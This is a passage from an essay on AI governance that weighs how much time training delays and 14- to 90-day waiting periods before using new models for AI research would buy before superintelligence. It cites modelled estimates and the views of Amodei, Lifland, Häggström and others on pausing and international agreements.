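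The delay is still useful despite the small estimate, because it gives the security team six more weeks before there are new weights to protect, which was one of the delay's stated purposes. But the small estimate means that a delay in training is a poor measure of how much extra time the world has to prepare.

Restricting how companies use AI in research has a larger effect. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland's team modelled both, assuming that companies keep them up throughout takeoff:

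| Measure | Median delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Median delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The delay accumulates because each generation of AI starts helping with the next one later. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and they calculate that a 60-day wait would provide about four months. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had already called for a complete stop, is harsher about the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei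 quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

These measures change the leverage calculation, which so far has treated AI's arrival date as something people can prepare for but not change. If the measures can delay AI, acting early is valuable partly because it makes short timelines less likely. But time gained by deliberately delaying AI may be worth less than MacAskill and Taylor's comparison of 2027 with 2035 suggests. They expect a slower takeoff on longer timelines partly because late arrival would mean that AI is hard to improve. A pause doesn't make AI harder to improve, so progress could still be very fast once the pause ends.

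How much delay to seek depends on how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks companies can make the risks very small with the right choices, and opposes a full stop because authoritarian states might then build superintelligence first. Lifland thinks the work needs many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and would pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040. If Lifland is right about how long the work takes, waiting periods of a few months would be too short, and negotiations with China would have to begin well before anyone knew which timeline was correct.
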